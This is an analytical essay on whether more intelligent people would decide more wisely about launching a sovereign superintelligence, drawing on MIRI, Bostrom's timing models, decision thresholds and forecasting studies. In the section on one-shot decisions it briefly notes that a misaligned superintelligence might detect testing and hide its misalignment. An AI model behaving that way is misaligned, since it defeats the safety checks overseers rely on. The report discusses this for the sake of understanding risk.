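# Would more intelligent people make wiser decisions about deploying superintelligence?

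## The proposal to enhance people before deciding on a sovereign AI

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) want humanity to make people more intelligent before deciding whether to build a superintelligence that acts on its own. A superintelligence is an AI system that outthinks the best human minds in practically every field. These writers believe that nobody knows how to align such a system, which means building it so that it reliably does what is good for people. They think a misaligned one would very probably kill everyone. They also suspect that the technical problem of alignment is too hard for current researchers, so they want better researchers and, later, better decision-makers.

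The proposal makes the seemingly obvious assumption that more intelligent people would better judge whether to start a sovereign AI. This assumption matters because the decision may be irreversible.

### Task AI and sovereign AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted superintelligent systems by the role their makers give them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie receives a high-level command, carries it out and waits for the next one. A sovereign has "an open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and pursues broad, possibly very long-range objectives.

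Arbital, an online encyclopaedia on which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others wrote about alignment, calls the genie a task-directed AGI, which this report shortens to "task AI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with at least the breadth of human ability. Someone might order a task AI to find a cure for one type of cancer, and its work would end once the cure existed, whereas a sovereign AI whose goal was to make the world go well would never finish.

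Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives four reasons why a task AI might be easier to make safe:

- It can ask its users what they meant, before and during the job, provided that it notices the ambiguity.
- It needs only as much power as the job requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could.
- The job has an end. It takes a bounded amount of effort in a bounded region of space and time, so the system gains nothing by carrying on.
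- The makers have less to describe. Conveying "cure cancer" to a machine, with all the side effects it must avoid, is difficult, but conveying everything of value is probably harder still.

For the same reasons, a sovereign needs stronger guarantees. Users who describe a task badly to a task AI may, with luck, see the bad result and give no further orders. The makers of a sovereign would have no such chance to stop, so they must be right beforehand about what goals the system should have and whether it will keep them after rewriting itself many times. Even so, Arbital estimates that choosing a task AI might reduce the problem only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Whoever commands a task AI would also be tempted to misuse it for as long as it runs.

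One commenter beneath the Arbital page disputes that the gap is so wide, arguing that a system which had to consult people on every medium-term decision would soon become impractical, and that one which predicted its users' answers could do the same work with little extra danger. The other participant in the exchange thinks there is a better than even chance that a sovereign is much harder to build and to confirm that one has built. But he or she also allows that nearly all the difficulty may lie in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify. A sovereign would then be only about one per cent harder, so anyone who could build a safe task AI could almost build a safe sovereign, and the case for waiting would have to rest on doubt about what a sovereign should pursue.

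### How the plan took shape

Most of the thinking about this sequence happened in or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Yudkowsky co-founded under another name in 2000. In its first decade, the institute aimed to design a benevolent sovereign. It is unclear exactly when Yudkowsky and his colleagues turned to a task AI instead, but the new plan had been published by December 2017.

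In its fundraising post that month, MIRI (2017) worked backwards from the outcome it wanted, in which humanity eventually works out the best long-run future and brings it about. MIRI argued that people can currently say very little with confidence about that future, and that anyone who rushed to lock in a favourite version would probably make catastrophic mistakes. A stable period therefore has to come first, in which decision-makers might develop "better judgment, insight, and reasoning skills" and researchers might solve alignment for fully autonomous systems. Before that period can begin, someone has to end what MIRI called the acute risk period, the years in which a careless AGI project could destroy everything. MIRI expected a careful project to do this with a task AI that was no more capable than necessary and would automate a small set of science and engineering jobs. MIRI did not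 specify in the post how the decision-makers would acquire better judgment.

Hopes for the technical half of this plan faded. Nate Soares, then MIRI's head, wrote in December 2020 that the research push begun in 2017 had largely failed, and MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The institute now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to a footnote in the announcement, Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They thought it should instead enhance human cognition, for instance by uploading (running a computer emulation of a particular person's brain), and let the resulting smarter people work out alignment. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope for technical work.

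The idea also had supporters outside the institute. A commenter on MIRI's announcement quoted the answer then leading a prediction market on how AGI might turn out well, in which the world coordinates to prevent powerful AGI for long enough to develop enhancement, uploading or something similar.

In its present form the sequence has four steps.

1. Governments stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares insist that enhancement cannot run alongside an AI race, because even enhanced researchers would probably lose it.
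2. Scientists raise human intelligence, by genetic means, by uploading or by some other route. AI might lend a hand. Yudkowsky and Soares mention narrow systems for biotechnology, and Arbital lists among the open problems for a task AI how one would order the emulation of a human brain and get back a mind that is not psychotic.
3. The enhanced people work on alignment for years or decades, without competitors at their heels.
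4. People decide whether to start a sovereign AI, to go on waiting, or never to build one.

Proponents say least about the last step, the decision itself. Yudkowsky and Soares want the enhanced people to be visibly altruistic from the start, to gain intelligence only slowly, and to work in a well-designed institution. They grant that worrying about a power grab is reasonable, but they do not say who would make the final decision or by what rule. This is a considerable gap, because the earlier steps are meant largely to make that decision go well.

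### What the main proponents want

Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a large number of researchers "one or two steps" beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. These researchers would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it very uncertain whether such a plan would work, but present it as the most promising of several that humanity should explore once the AI companies have shut down.

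Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to advance human germline engineering, according to the notes for the Doom Debates podcast episode *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025). In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he argues that navigating the creation of AGI will probably require solving philosophical problems that the present population could not solve in the decades available. His goal is many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the average. He too puts a pause first, but he writes in *New cause area* that "in the long run, you still need an out". He guesses there that having this way out in 40 years instead of 50 would lower existential risk by about one percentage point. He is not sure that enhancement would lower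 the risk, however, and has published a list of ways it could make matters worse, *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA is human intelligence amplification).

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing critic of MIRI's strategy, came to the idea earlier and for different reasons. In 2004 he was urging Yudkowsky's institute to publicise the dangers of unsafe AI and plan for intelligence amplification, instead of building a benevolent AI itself. Later he suggested investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce people of von Neumann's calibre, while trying to delay AI until they had grown up. He thinks humans are terrible at philosophy and strategy compared with technology, so a small team in a hurry could face a danger it was unable to recognise, even if alignment proved easy. He considers better strategic thinking more robustly good in people than in AI systems, where he thinks it could do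 harm as well as good. But he sees no obvious way to improve it in people, and he tentatively concludes that humanity should try to pause or slow AI to gain time.

### Solving, checking and deciding

These authors want enhanced people for several kinds of work, and it is easy to run them together.

Solving alignment requires inventing a design for a superintelligence that keeps acting in the interests of the people it affects. Yudkowsky and Soares have this task in mind when they speak of Einstein, who reached general relativity largely through thought, with little evidence.

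Checking a claimed solution is a different skill. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans are not at the level where thinking they have an answer "strongly correlates with them actually having a solution". They compare humans to alchemists, who could in principle have noticed that they did not know how to make gold but reliably failed to. An alchemist's mistake did little harm, but someone who starts a superintelligence based on an equally unfounded theory gets no second try.

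Even if a design passes every test anyone can think of, people must still decide whether to deploy it and for whose benefit, and genius in physics is of no obvious help with those decisions. Some risk will remain, and somebody must judge whether to accept it now or study the design for another ten years. Somebody must also choose the system's goals on behalf of billions of people who disagree about them, most of whom nobody has asked.

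(There is other useful work for clever people too. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's website, mentions treaties and social norms, and faster progress in medicine that would weaken the excuse for rushing. All of this would help to keep a halt in place.)

To make wise decisions about deploying superintelligence, people must be able to tell a safe design from an unsafe one. Without that ability, they will decide badly however good their intentions. Even if more intelligent people were better at solving the technical problems, that would not show that they would decide more wisely. Enhancement might even make the decision worse, if the number of convincing designs grew faster than people's ability to find their flaws.

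### Intelligence, rationality, wisdom and values

Intelligence here means general problem-solving ability. Psychologists measure it with IQ tests, scaled so that the average score is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores spread around the average, is 15. About two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115. Roughly one person in 44 scores above 130, and one in 740 above 145.

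Benson-Tilsen's goal is far off this scale. Six standard deviations above average would be an IQ of 190, or about one person in a billion, and seven would be 205, or about one in a trillion. Among eight billion people, the bell curve therefore predicts perhaps eight with an IQ of at least 190 and almost certainly none with 205. No test measures such scores, which are extrapolated well past the range where testers have data. An IQ score also shows only how a person ranks among others, not how much better they solve problems. All the evidence on how intelligence affects judgment comes from people far below Benson-Tilsen's target.

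Rationality means forming beliefs that fit the evidence and making choices that serve one's goals. Psychologists test it with reasoning tasks, such as asking people to rate an argument whose conclusion they dislike. Rationality differs from intelligence because a person can be very quick at finding arguments and use that ability to defend whatever they already believed.

Wisdom is good judgment about uncertain matters that affect several interests, and it includes an awareness of one's own limits. An engineer who is 95 per cent sure, with good reason, that a design is safe and starts the machine without consulting anyone may have reasoned well given her own goals, but few people would call her wise. Researchers measure wisdom in different ways, so any claim that it rises with intelligence depends partly on the measure used.

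MIRI's history is a reason for caution about linking values to intelligence. The institute set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence entails greater morality. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky then concluded that he had been completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. His mistake was about machines, and he and Soares are more hopeful about people because they think even the smartest humans share the basic prosocial motives of the rest. Benson-Tilsen goes further in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), arguing that judgment and wisdom are themselves difficult cognitive tasks and that even values depend on understanding, so all of them should benefit from more brainpower. That is partly a claim about human psychology, and psychologists have tested parts of it on people within the ordinary range of IQ.

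## What the people who decide have to get right

Suppose the halt on AI development has held, enhanced researchers have worked for decades, and a team presents a finished design for a sovereign AI. The people who decide whether to start it need to know how likely the design is to be safe and how good the alternative is, because waiting has its own drawbacks and benefits. They must also decide whose values the system should serve. And they need the will to act on their answers, since a committee can rightly decide to wait and then give in to impatient backers, or keep postponing a launch it believes is right.

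### When to deploy and when to wait

In the simplest model of the decision, a good outcome is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and waiting is worth some value *w* in between. If a design is safe with probability *p*, deploying it is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 on average, which is *p*. The people deciding should therefore deploy it only if *p* is greater than *w*. If *w* is 0.9, they should deploy only if the risk of catastrophe is below 10 per cent.

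The value of waiting, *w*, covers everything that may follow from not deploying today, including the chance to deploy a better design later. It is high if designs are improving quickly, and low if life in the meantime is short or dangerous. Two people can agree exactly on how safe a design is and still disagree about deploying it, because they value waiting differently.

### What sets the value of waiting

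Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how long people should wait before launching superintelligence if they count only the interests of those now alive. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served people well could probably cure most of what kills them.

His first model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching therefore raises life expectancy so long as the risk of universal death is below 97 per cent. In the terms used here, *w* is 40/1,400, or about 0.03. That figure depends heavily on how much the medicine extends life. If superintelligence added only 20 years,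 *w* would be 40/60, or 0.67.

Bostrom's next model allows a later launch, not just a choice between now and never. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk of catastrophe. A short delay makes the launch a little safer, but some people die before they can benefit from it. The two effects balance when the risk equals (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). At any lower risk, launching at once is best.

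Bostrom does not express this result as a threshold for safety, but it is easy to convert into one. With no safety progress, *w* is 0.03, as before. If safety work cuts the risk by 1 per cent a year, *w* is about 0.31. At 10 per cent a year it is 0.81, and at 20 per cent a year it is 0.90. So even people who care only about the living should be quite demanding about safety if safety research is making progress.

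A demanding threshold doesn't have to mean a long wait. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, the best delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, but only 3.9 years if it halves every year, because the work is finished sooner. Bostrom finds very long delays worthwhile only when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

This is awkward for the enhancement proposal. Its supporters hope to speed up safety research, but that could happen only after a new generation has grown up or uploading works. Suppose that waiting 40 years guaranteed a safe launch. With Bostrom's death rates, 63 per cent of the people now alive would be dead by then, and *w* would be about 0.39. Someone who cared only about people now alive should then prefer a launch today with a 40 per cent chance of being safe to waiting. Few supporters of enhancement would accept that, because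 they also count the people who would live later.

For those later people, a delay of 40 years matters almost not at all compared with the loss of the whole future. The main drawback of waiting is then that something else might destroy civilisation first. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the danger from AI is large relative to all other dangers combined, and tends to increase it otherwise. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derives a rule that humanity should launch when another year of safety work would improve its chances by no more than that year's other dangers would reduce them. Binder was surprised how easily this rule could justify a risk of a few per cent, a level that puts *w* somewhere in the upper nineties. He also notes that selfish actors should accept more risk than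 humanity as a whole should.

Most of Bostrom's critics attack his choice to leave future people out. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that this settles the answer in advance. By the same reasoning, he says, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on tenuous chances of immortality. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objects that besides long and pleasant lives, the living also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the standpoint all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. Another commenter defended him, arguing that people's spending, politics and family sizes suggest they care mainly about those already alive.

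A reader commenting on the online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the delays for people who would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Even this modest concern for future generations raised the best delay from 8 months to 11 years, assuming a 20 per cent initial risk that falls by 10 per cent a year. (The same reader found a mistake in Bostrom's table of delays. With a 95 per cent initial risk and 1 per cent progress, the formula gives 31.4 years instead of the printed 14.3.)

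Better medicine would undo much of it too. Bostrom agrees that if people could expect to live much longer without superintelligence, they could reasonably wait much longer for it. Another commenter thought his paper overlooked how many ambitious benefits people might get from less autonomous, less general AI systems. For example, a task AI that cured diseases would raise *w*, and with it the standard that a sovereign AI has to meet.

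Bostrom also cares about when the wait happens, because he expects safety research to go fastest in the first year or so after a system is ready to launch, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore advises moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The enhancement proposal puts the long wait before anyone builds such a system. Bostrom's schedule is better if people can safely study a superintelligence that they do not yet know how to align, which Yudkowsky and Soares are unlikely to accept. Bostrom also takes the rate of safety progress as given in his models, whereas the point of enhancement is to raise it.

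So *w* could be almost anything from 0.03 to nearly 1, depending on whose lives count and how fast safety research can go. More intelligence might well help people judge how fast the research can go, but it is much less clear that it would help them decide whose lives count.

### One choice and no feedback

The comparison with surgery fails in one respect, because nobody has ever started a superintelligence. A heart surgeon has operated on many patients, and the hospital can count how many survived.

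The people deciding whether to start a sovereign AI cannot test their judgment in the usual way, by making many predictions and seeing how they turn out. If they start an unsafe one, nobody may be left to learn from the mistake. If they reject a design, they never find out whether it would have been safe, so even a long series of rejections would not show them how accurate their judgment is.

The people who decide could practise on substitutes for superintelligence, such as weaker AI systems. But a good record with weak systems may not carry over to one that can detect it is being tested. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might well hide its misalignment.

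Tests may also be too coarse, even if the system does not cheat. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 per cent risk eight times in ten, so a single pass is only weak evidence that a system is the safer of the two. If the risks stayed fixed, it would take six passes in a row to double the odds that it is. Bostrom writes that such tests are better at separating "clearly terrible" from "not obviously terrible". With *w* near 0.9, though, the decision depends on the difference between 10 and 20 per cent. Across his eight scenarios, the effect of testing on the average risk at launch ranged from a fall of 3.6 percentage points to a rise of 1.5. The risk can rise because good test results can also justify launching sooner.

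Wrongly starting an unsafe design is a much worse mistake than wrongly rejecting a safe one, because it cannot be undone, while people who reject a safe design lose some time and can reconsider next year. The model already accounts for this, since the right to reconsider is part of what makes waiting valuable.

Bostrom grants that superintelligence may arrive through a series of gradual deployments rather than a single launch. People would then find it much easier to judge well, because they would learn something from each deployment and could withdraw the systems for as long as those systems were weak enough to be withdrawn.

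### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the deciders' skill and on whether they know how skilled they are.

Suppose that one proposed design in five is safe and that *w* is 0.9. A judge studies each design and scores the evidence that it is safe. The scores of unsafe designs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of safe designs follow the same curve, shifted to an average of *d*. So *d* measures discrimination, the judge's ability to tell safe designs from unsafe ones. A randomly chosen safe design outscores a randomly chosen unsafe one about 75% of the time when *d* is 1, 92% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 3.

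Before looking at the evidence, the judge should put the odds that a design is safe at 1 to 4. To deploy, the judge needs odds of at least 9 to 1, so the evidence must be at least 36 times as likely to come from a safe design as from an unsafe one. For these bell curves, the score must be at least *d*/2 + (ln 36)/*d*, where ln 36 is about 3.58.

| Judge | Score needed | Safe designs approved | Unsafe designs approved | Approved designs that are safe |
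|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 1, and knows it | 4.08 | 0.1% | 0.002% | 92% |
| *d* = 2, and knows it | 2.79 | 21% | 0.26% | 95% |
| *d* = 3, and knows it | 2.69 | 62% | 0.35% | 98% |
| *d* = 1, but believes it is 3 | 2.69 | 4.5% | 0.35% | 76% |

The first three judges are calibrated, which means that their confidence matches how often they are right. More than 90 per cent of the designs each one approves are safe, as the threshold requires, but they differ in how many safe designs they approve. The weakest approves only one safe design in a thousand, so humanity goes on waiting even when a good design is available. The best approves well over half.

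The fourth judge is as poor at telling designs apart as the first but applies the standard suited to an expert. Out of 1,000 proposals, this judge would on average approve 9 safe designs and 3 unsafe ones. Each approval has a 76 per cent chance of going well, but waiting is worth 0.9, so humanity would do better if this judge never approved anything.

People therefore need discrimination to approve good designs and calibration to keep bad ones out. If enhancement raised their *d* from 1 to 3 and they adjusted their confidence to match, the benefit would be enormous. If it made them feel like experts without improving their discrimination, they would be more dangerous than before. Underestimating their discrimination would be much less harmful. A judge with a *d* of 3 who believed it was 1 would still approve 14 per cent of the safe designs and almost none of the unsafe ones.

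Ordinarily, the fourth judge would eventually notice that only 76 per cent of approved designs succeed, rather than the expected 98 per cent. A single irreversible launch provides no such record, so the people deciding would have to learn how far to trust themselves from other kinds of judgment.

Good judges can also be wrong about how common safe designs are. Suppose enhanced researchers produced so many clever but flawed designs that only one in 50 was safe, while the judge still assumed one in five. Even with a *d* of 3, only 78 per cent of the designs the judge approved would be safe.

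The example also depends on *w* being high. If *w* were 0.03, as in Bostrom's now-or-never model, an average proposal with a 20 per cent chance of being safe would pass before anyone examined it, and skill in examining designs would matter far less.

### Whose values, and what else the model leaves out

A judge with perfect discrimination and calibration would still not know whose values the system should serve. A sovereign AI could do exactly what its makers intended and benefit only them. Arbital points out that with a sovereign, the temptation to abuse power arises mainly during development. Whoever chooses its goals therefore has to choose fairly before the AI starts running.

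People have to choose whose values to align an AI with before they can align it, so they cannot leave that choice to an aligned superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses the view that people need to solve only alignment beforehand, because an aligned superintelligence could then solve the other problems. That may work for many of them.

People also disagree about *w* itself. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while healthy and comfortable people can afford to wait. A committee of healthy, highly intelligent young people could therefore judge the evidence perfectly and still pick a date that suits people like themselves. Häggström thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent before a launch, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. The threshold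 rule doesn't address consent either, so deciders can use it to judge when a gamble is favourable, but not whether they are entitled to take it on behalf of everyone else.

The scale from 0 to 1 is also too short, because some outcomes might be worse than extinction, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the system. If the bad outcome were worth −1 instead of 0, launching at a *w* of 0.9 would require a 95 per cent chance of safety instead of 90. The model also leaves out outcomes between success and catastrophe, and it assumes a single decider, although several groups might each be able to launch.

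Finally, the model assumes that people act on their own estimates. Bostrom notes that safety tests are of little use unless the people in charge let the results change their decision. He also worries that people could postpone a launch endlessly, as a swimmer who has resolved to go in may keep balking at the cold water. Or the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades. Competition would normally put a stop to such delays, but Bostrom thinks they are more of a danger where one international body controls the timing. The enhancement proposal would probably need such a body to enforce its halt.

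## Why greater intelligence should improve the decision

In the worked example, the dangerous judge could barely tell safe designs from unsafe ones but believed they could tell them apart well. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's AI researchers are roughly like this, and that somewhat more intelligent people might not be.

### Knowing when you have the answer

The website of *If Anyone Builds It* compares humans to alchemists and adds that knowing how to make gold should feel different from merely believing that one knows. Modern scientists also have trouble telling the difference. They grow attached to their theories and give them up only after experiments have repeatedly refuted them, and some never do.

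Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a human weakness, not a law of nature. A more careful and self-aware person would notice when they were inventing reasons for a conclusion they had already reached, or looking only for evidence that confirmed it. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would no longer be systematically overconfident or underconfident in unfamiliar fields, and when they expected an idea to work, it would. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann "might begin to" correct their own flaws in this way.

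Some of these claims are better supported than others. There is historical evidence that clever people often think they have a solution when they don't. There is also a fairly strong argument that people could be better at noticing this, since some already notice more reliably than others, and it would be odd if the best of them had reached the limit. But it is conjecture that one or two steps beyond Einstein would be enough. To support it, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that people get better at spotting their own errors as they become more intelligent, so that one could extend the trend, and they don't show this.

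Einstein's discovery of general relativity shows that a person can find the right answer from very little evidence, but not that the person will know when he has found it. Einstein spent much of his last thirty years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, and announced several versions that he later abandoned.

Yudkowsky and Soares also predict improvements in both discrimination and calibration. The full benefit depends on having both, as in the worked example.

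Yudkowsky and Soares oppose having AI systems solve alignment partly because nobody could check the systems' proposals. Ordinary people would have similar difficulty checking proposals from researchers whose intelligence had been enhanced far beyond their own, and would have to take them on trust. This would be less of a problem if the enhanced researchers shared ordinary human motives, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, because people would have less reason to fear deception, though they would still have to worry about honest mistakes.

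### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen offers a more general argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He does not think existential risk would fall if many people became less intelligent, and he finds it implausible that the present level of intelligence is exactly the best one for avoiding such risks. He concludes that raising it would probably reduce the risk. He calls this a three-line proof but admits that it is not actually a proof.

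The argument comes from *The Reversal Test*, by the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006). They suspected that many objections to cognitive enhancement were due to status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. One of their examples of this bias is a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Customers in both groups chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the group with the reliable supply preferred the combination they already had, as did 58 per cent of the other group. Only about 6 per cent of each group preferred what the other group had.

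Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse, we can ask whether decreasing it would make things better. If they think that would be worse too, they should explain why the present value is better than all the values near it. Few values can be better than all those near them, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

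The test shifts the burden of proof to opponents of a change, but does not prove that the change would be good. Opponents can sometimes meet that burden. Making everyone four inches taller, for example, would bring no obvious benefit and would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, the philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord missed another way to meet the burden, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

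The test favours enhancement when applied to the deployment decision alone. Hardly anyone would expect a committee to judge a design better if its members' IQs were 15 points lower, and it would be strange if their present IQs were the best possible for judging it.

Benson-Tilsen's version is about existential risk as a whole, where his first answer is weaker because a slightly less intelligent humanity might have needed another century to build dangerous AI. His argument is therefore more convincing in a world that has already halted AI development, where judgment matters more than how fast people can invent things.

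Bostrom and Ord note in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. The test therefore gives decent support for raising an IQ from 100 to 115, but much weaker support for raising it to 205.

### Institutions built for present abilities

Benson-Tilsen himself gives the best reply to the test, in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Society, including whatever ability it has to regulate dangerous technology, is adapted to people as they are now. A fast change in intelligence could disrupt that ability. For instance, ordinary people might find it harder to tell when an extremely intelligent person was mistaken, lying or overconfident. If so, the present level of intelligence could be a local optimum, because changing it in either direction would upset arrangements that depend on it.

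Bostrom and Ord also discuss adaptation, but they mean biological evolution. They point out that abstract reasoning is more useful in modern life than it was on the savannah, that food for a larger brain is no longer scarce, and that caesarean sections have relaxed the limit on the size of a baby's head. They add that evolution favours whatever helps people reproduce, which need not be good for them. These points may be right, but they don't apply to laws and institutions, which evolution did not produce.

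Their argument about transition costs is more relevant. They argue that society would bear these costs only once, whereas the benefits of higher intelligence would be permanent. Schools often rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons, so they could surely do it for more intelligent children. This is a good answer for most purposes, but it fails if someone makes an irreversible decision during the transition. A decade of weak oversight is temporary, but if someone starts an unsafe sovereign AI in that decade, there will be no permanent benefits to make up for it.

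Bostrom and Ord have a second test, which they think takes such costs into account. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would raise intelligence just enough to compensate. Surely people should take the therapy. Many years later the chemical begins to disappear, so people will gradually become more intelligent than they were before the contamination. Poisoning the water again to prevent this would be absurd, and Bostrom and Ord infer that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the chemical.

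The story is persuasive partly because the increase in intelligence is small, gradual and shared by everyone. It is good support for slow, widely shared enhancement, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a few hundred geniuses arriving within one generation.

So the adaptation reply seems to me more a reason to enhance people slowly, and to keep the launch of superintelligence well away from that transition, than a reason to leave intelligence where it is. A halt of several decades would allow time for institutions to adapt, but someone would have to change them.

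### Narrow targets and single attempts

Benson-Tilsen also argues that extra intelligence helps good projects more than bad ones. Doing harm takes little understanding. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon must know where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the patient afterwards. Making a pile of nuclear material melt down is easier than getting usable energy from it. He thinks AI is similar because only a narrow range of possible outcomes is good, so a system that kills everyone is much easier to make than one that benefits everyone. If people already know enough to do the harm, further intelligence will mainly increase their ability to do good.

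That condition is important. Suppose that, on some scale of ability, people can build an unsafe sovereign AI at level 5 and a safe one at level 8. Raising them from 6 to 9 is a great benefit because they can then build the safe one, but raising them from 4 to 6 enables them to build only the unsafe one. If AI companies are already close to building an unsafe superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, then humanity is near or past the lower level and Benson-Tilsen's argument works, but only if enhancement goes far enough.

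He acknowledges a version of this problem in his list of dangers. Research that makes AI more capable can use many moderately clever people, who can run experiments in parallel and see what works. He thinks alignment research gains most from adding extremely intelligent people, because it offers fewer useful experiments and its ideas depend more on one another. A modest rise in everyone's IQ might therefore speed up the dangerous research more than the safety research.

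Benson-Tilsen also argues that raising intelligence should help people trying to build a safe superintelligence more than those who merely want to build a powerful AI. The second group can fail a hundred times and learn from each failure. Because a safe superintelligence project gets no second try, it must rely on theory and foresight, and theory demands more intelligence than trial and error does. He thinks good government is a similar problem, since nobody can try out a series of American governments for a century each.

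This argument gives a good reason to think the task requires unusual ability, but it does not show that any human level of ability would be enough to make first attempts reliable. Einstein developed general relativity mainly through theoretical reasoning, and astronomers still tested it by measuring the bending of starlight. The argument would also be somewhat weaker if deployment were gradual, which Bostrom thinks is possible.

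Both arguments are about solving alignment, but better solutions would also make the decision easier. In the worked example, only one proposed design in five was safe, and a judge with a *d* of 2 approved 21 per cent of the safe ones. If half of all proposals were safe, the same judge would approve 46 per cent of the safe ones, because the judge would need evidence only 9 times as likely to come from a safe design as from an unsafe one, instead of 36 times.

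Enhanced people might also make it easier to wait. Benson-Tilsen expects that with millions of geniuses already working on cancer and ageing, there would be less reason to gamble on AI for the same benefits. Like a task AI that cured diseases, enhanced people would raise *w* without anyone having to judge a design.

### How much ability helps forecasters

The arguments so far are about hypothetical people. The Good Judgment Project provides some evidence about existing people. This research team entered a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, and beat the competing university teams two years in a row.

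*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 of the project's forecasters, who made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years. They forecast on 199 questions that IARPA chose, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through January 2012. They gave probabilities, which they could change until the question closed.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible answer, they squared the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if not), then added up the results. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Someone who gives an event a 75 per cent chance scores 0.125 if it happens. The forecasters averaged 0.30. They would have averaged 0.53 if they had given every possible answer to a question the same probability.

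Before the forecasting began, participants took several tests of cognitive ability, including one with abstract patterns to complete and another with questions designed to tempt people into an obvious but wrong answer. Their combined ability score had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Political knowledge had the same correlation with accuracy. Ability still predicted accuracy after Mellers and colleagues accounted for training and teamwork, both of which also helped.

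A correlation of 0.22 is real but small, and means that differences in ability account for about 5 per cent of the differences in accuracy. How often people updated their forecasts predicted accuracy much better, with a correlation of 0.49. More intelligent forecasters updated more often, which explains part of their advantage.

The figure probably understates the importance of intelligence. Everyone in the study had a degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. On the test with tempting wrong answers, they did about as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Because the participants were all able, ability couldn't explain much of the difference in their accuracy. The tests were also short and therefore imprecise. The pattern test alone had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy, which rises to about 0.29 after correcting for random error in both measurements.

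The correlation between the pattern test and accuracy fell from 0.22 for the first 50 questions to 0.10 for the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had said beforehand that such a decline would suggest that practice reduces the advantage of greater ability, at least among people who are already able. Nobody can practise starting a superintelligence, so the early correlation is perhaps more relevant to the deployment decision. This favours enhancement, but only tentatively, because the early and late questions were different.

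In other respects, forecasting in the tournament was much easier than the deployment decision would be. Forecasters got regular scores and could see their rankings. The average question was open for 109 days, and many concerned familiar kinds of event, such as elections and credit ratings. The Brier score also penalises unwarranted confidence equally in either direction, whereas approving an unsafe sovereign AI is far worse than rejecting a safe one. We also can't tell from the correlations whether the more able forecasters had better discrimination, better calibration or both, because the Brier score combines the two.

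*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015), by Mellers and colleagues, attributes the success of the tournament's best forecasters to intelligence, but also to thinking style, task-specific skills, motivation and a good working environment. The paper describes these people as "partly discovered and partly created".

### Does intelligence cause the better judgment?

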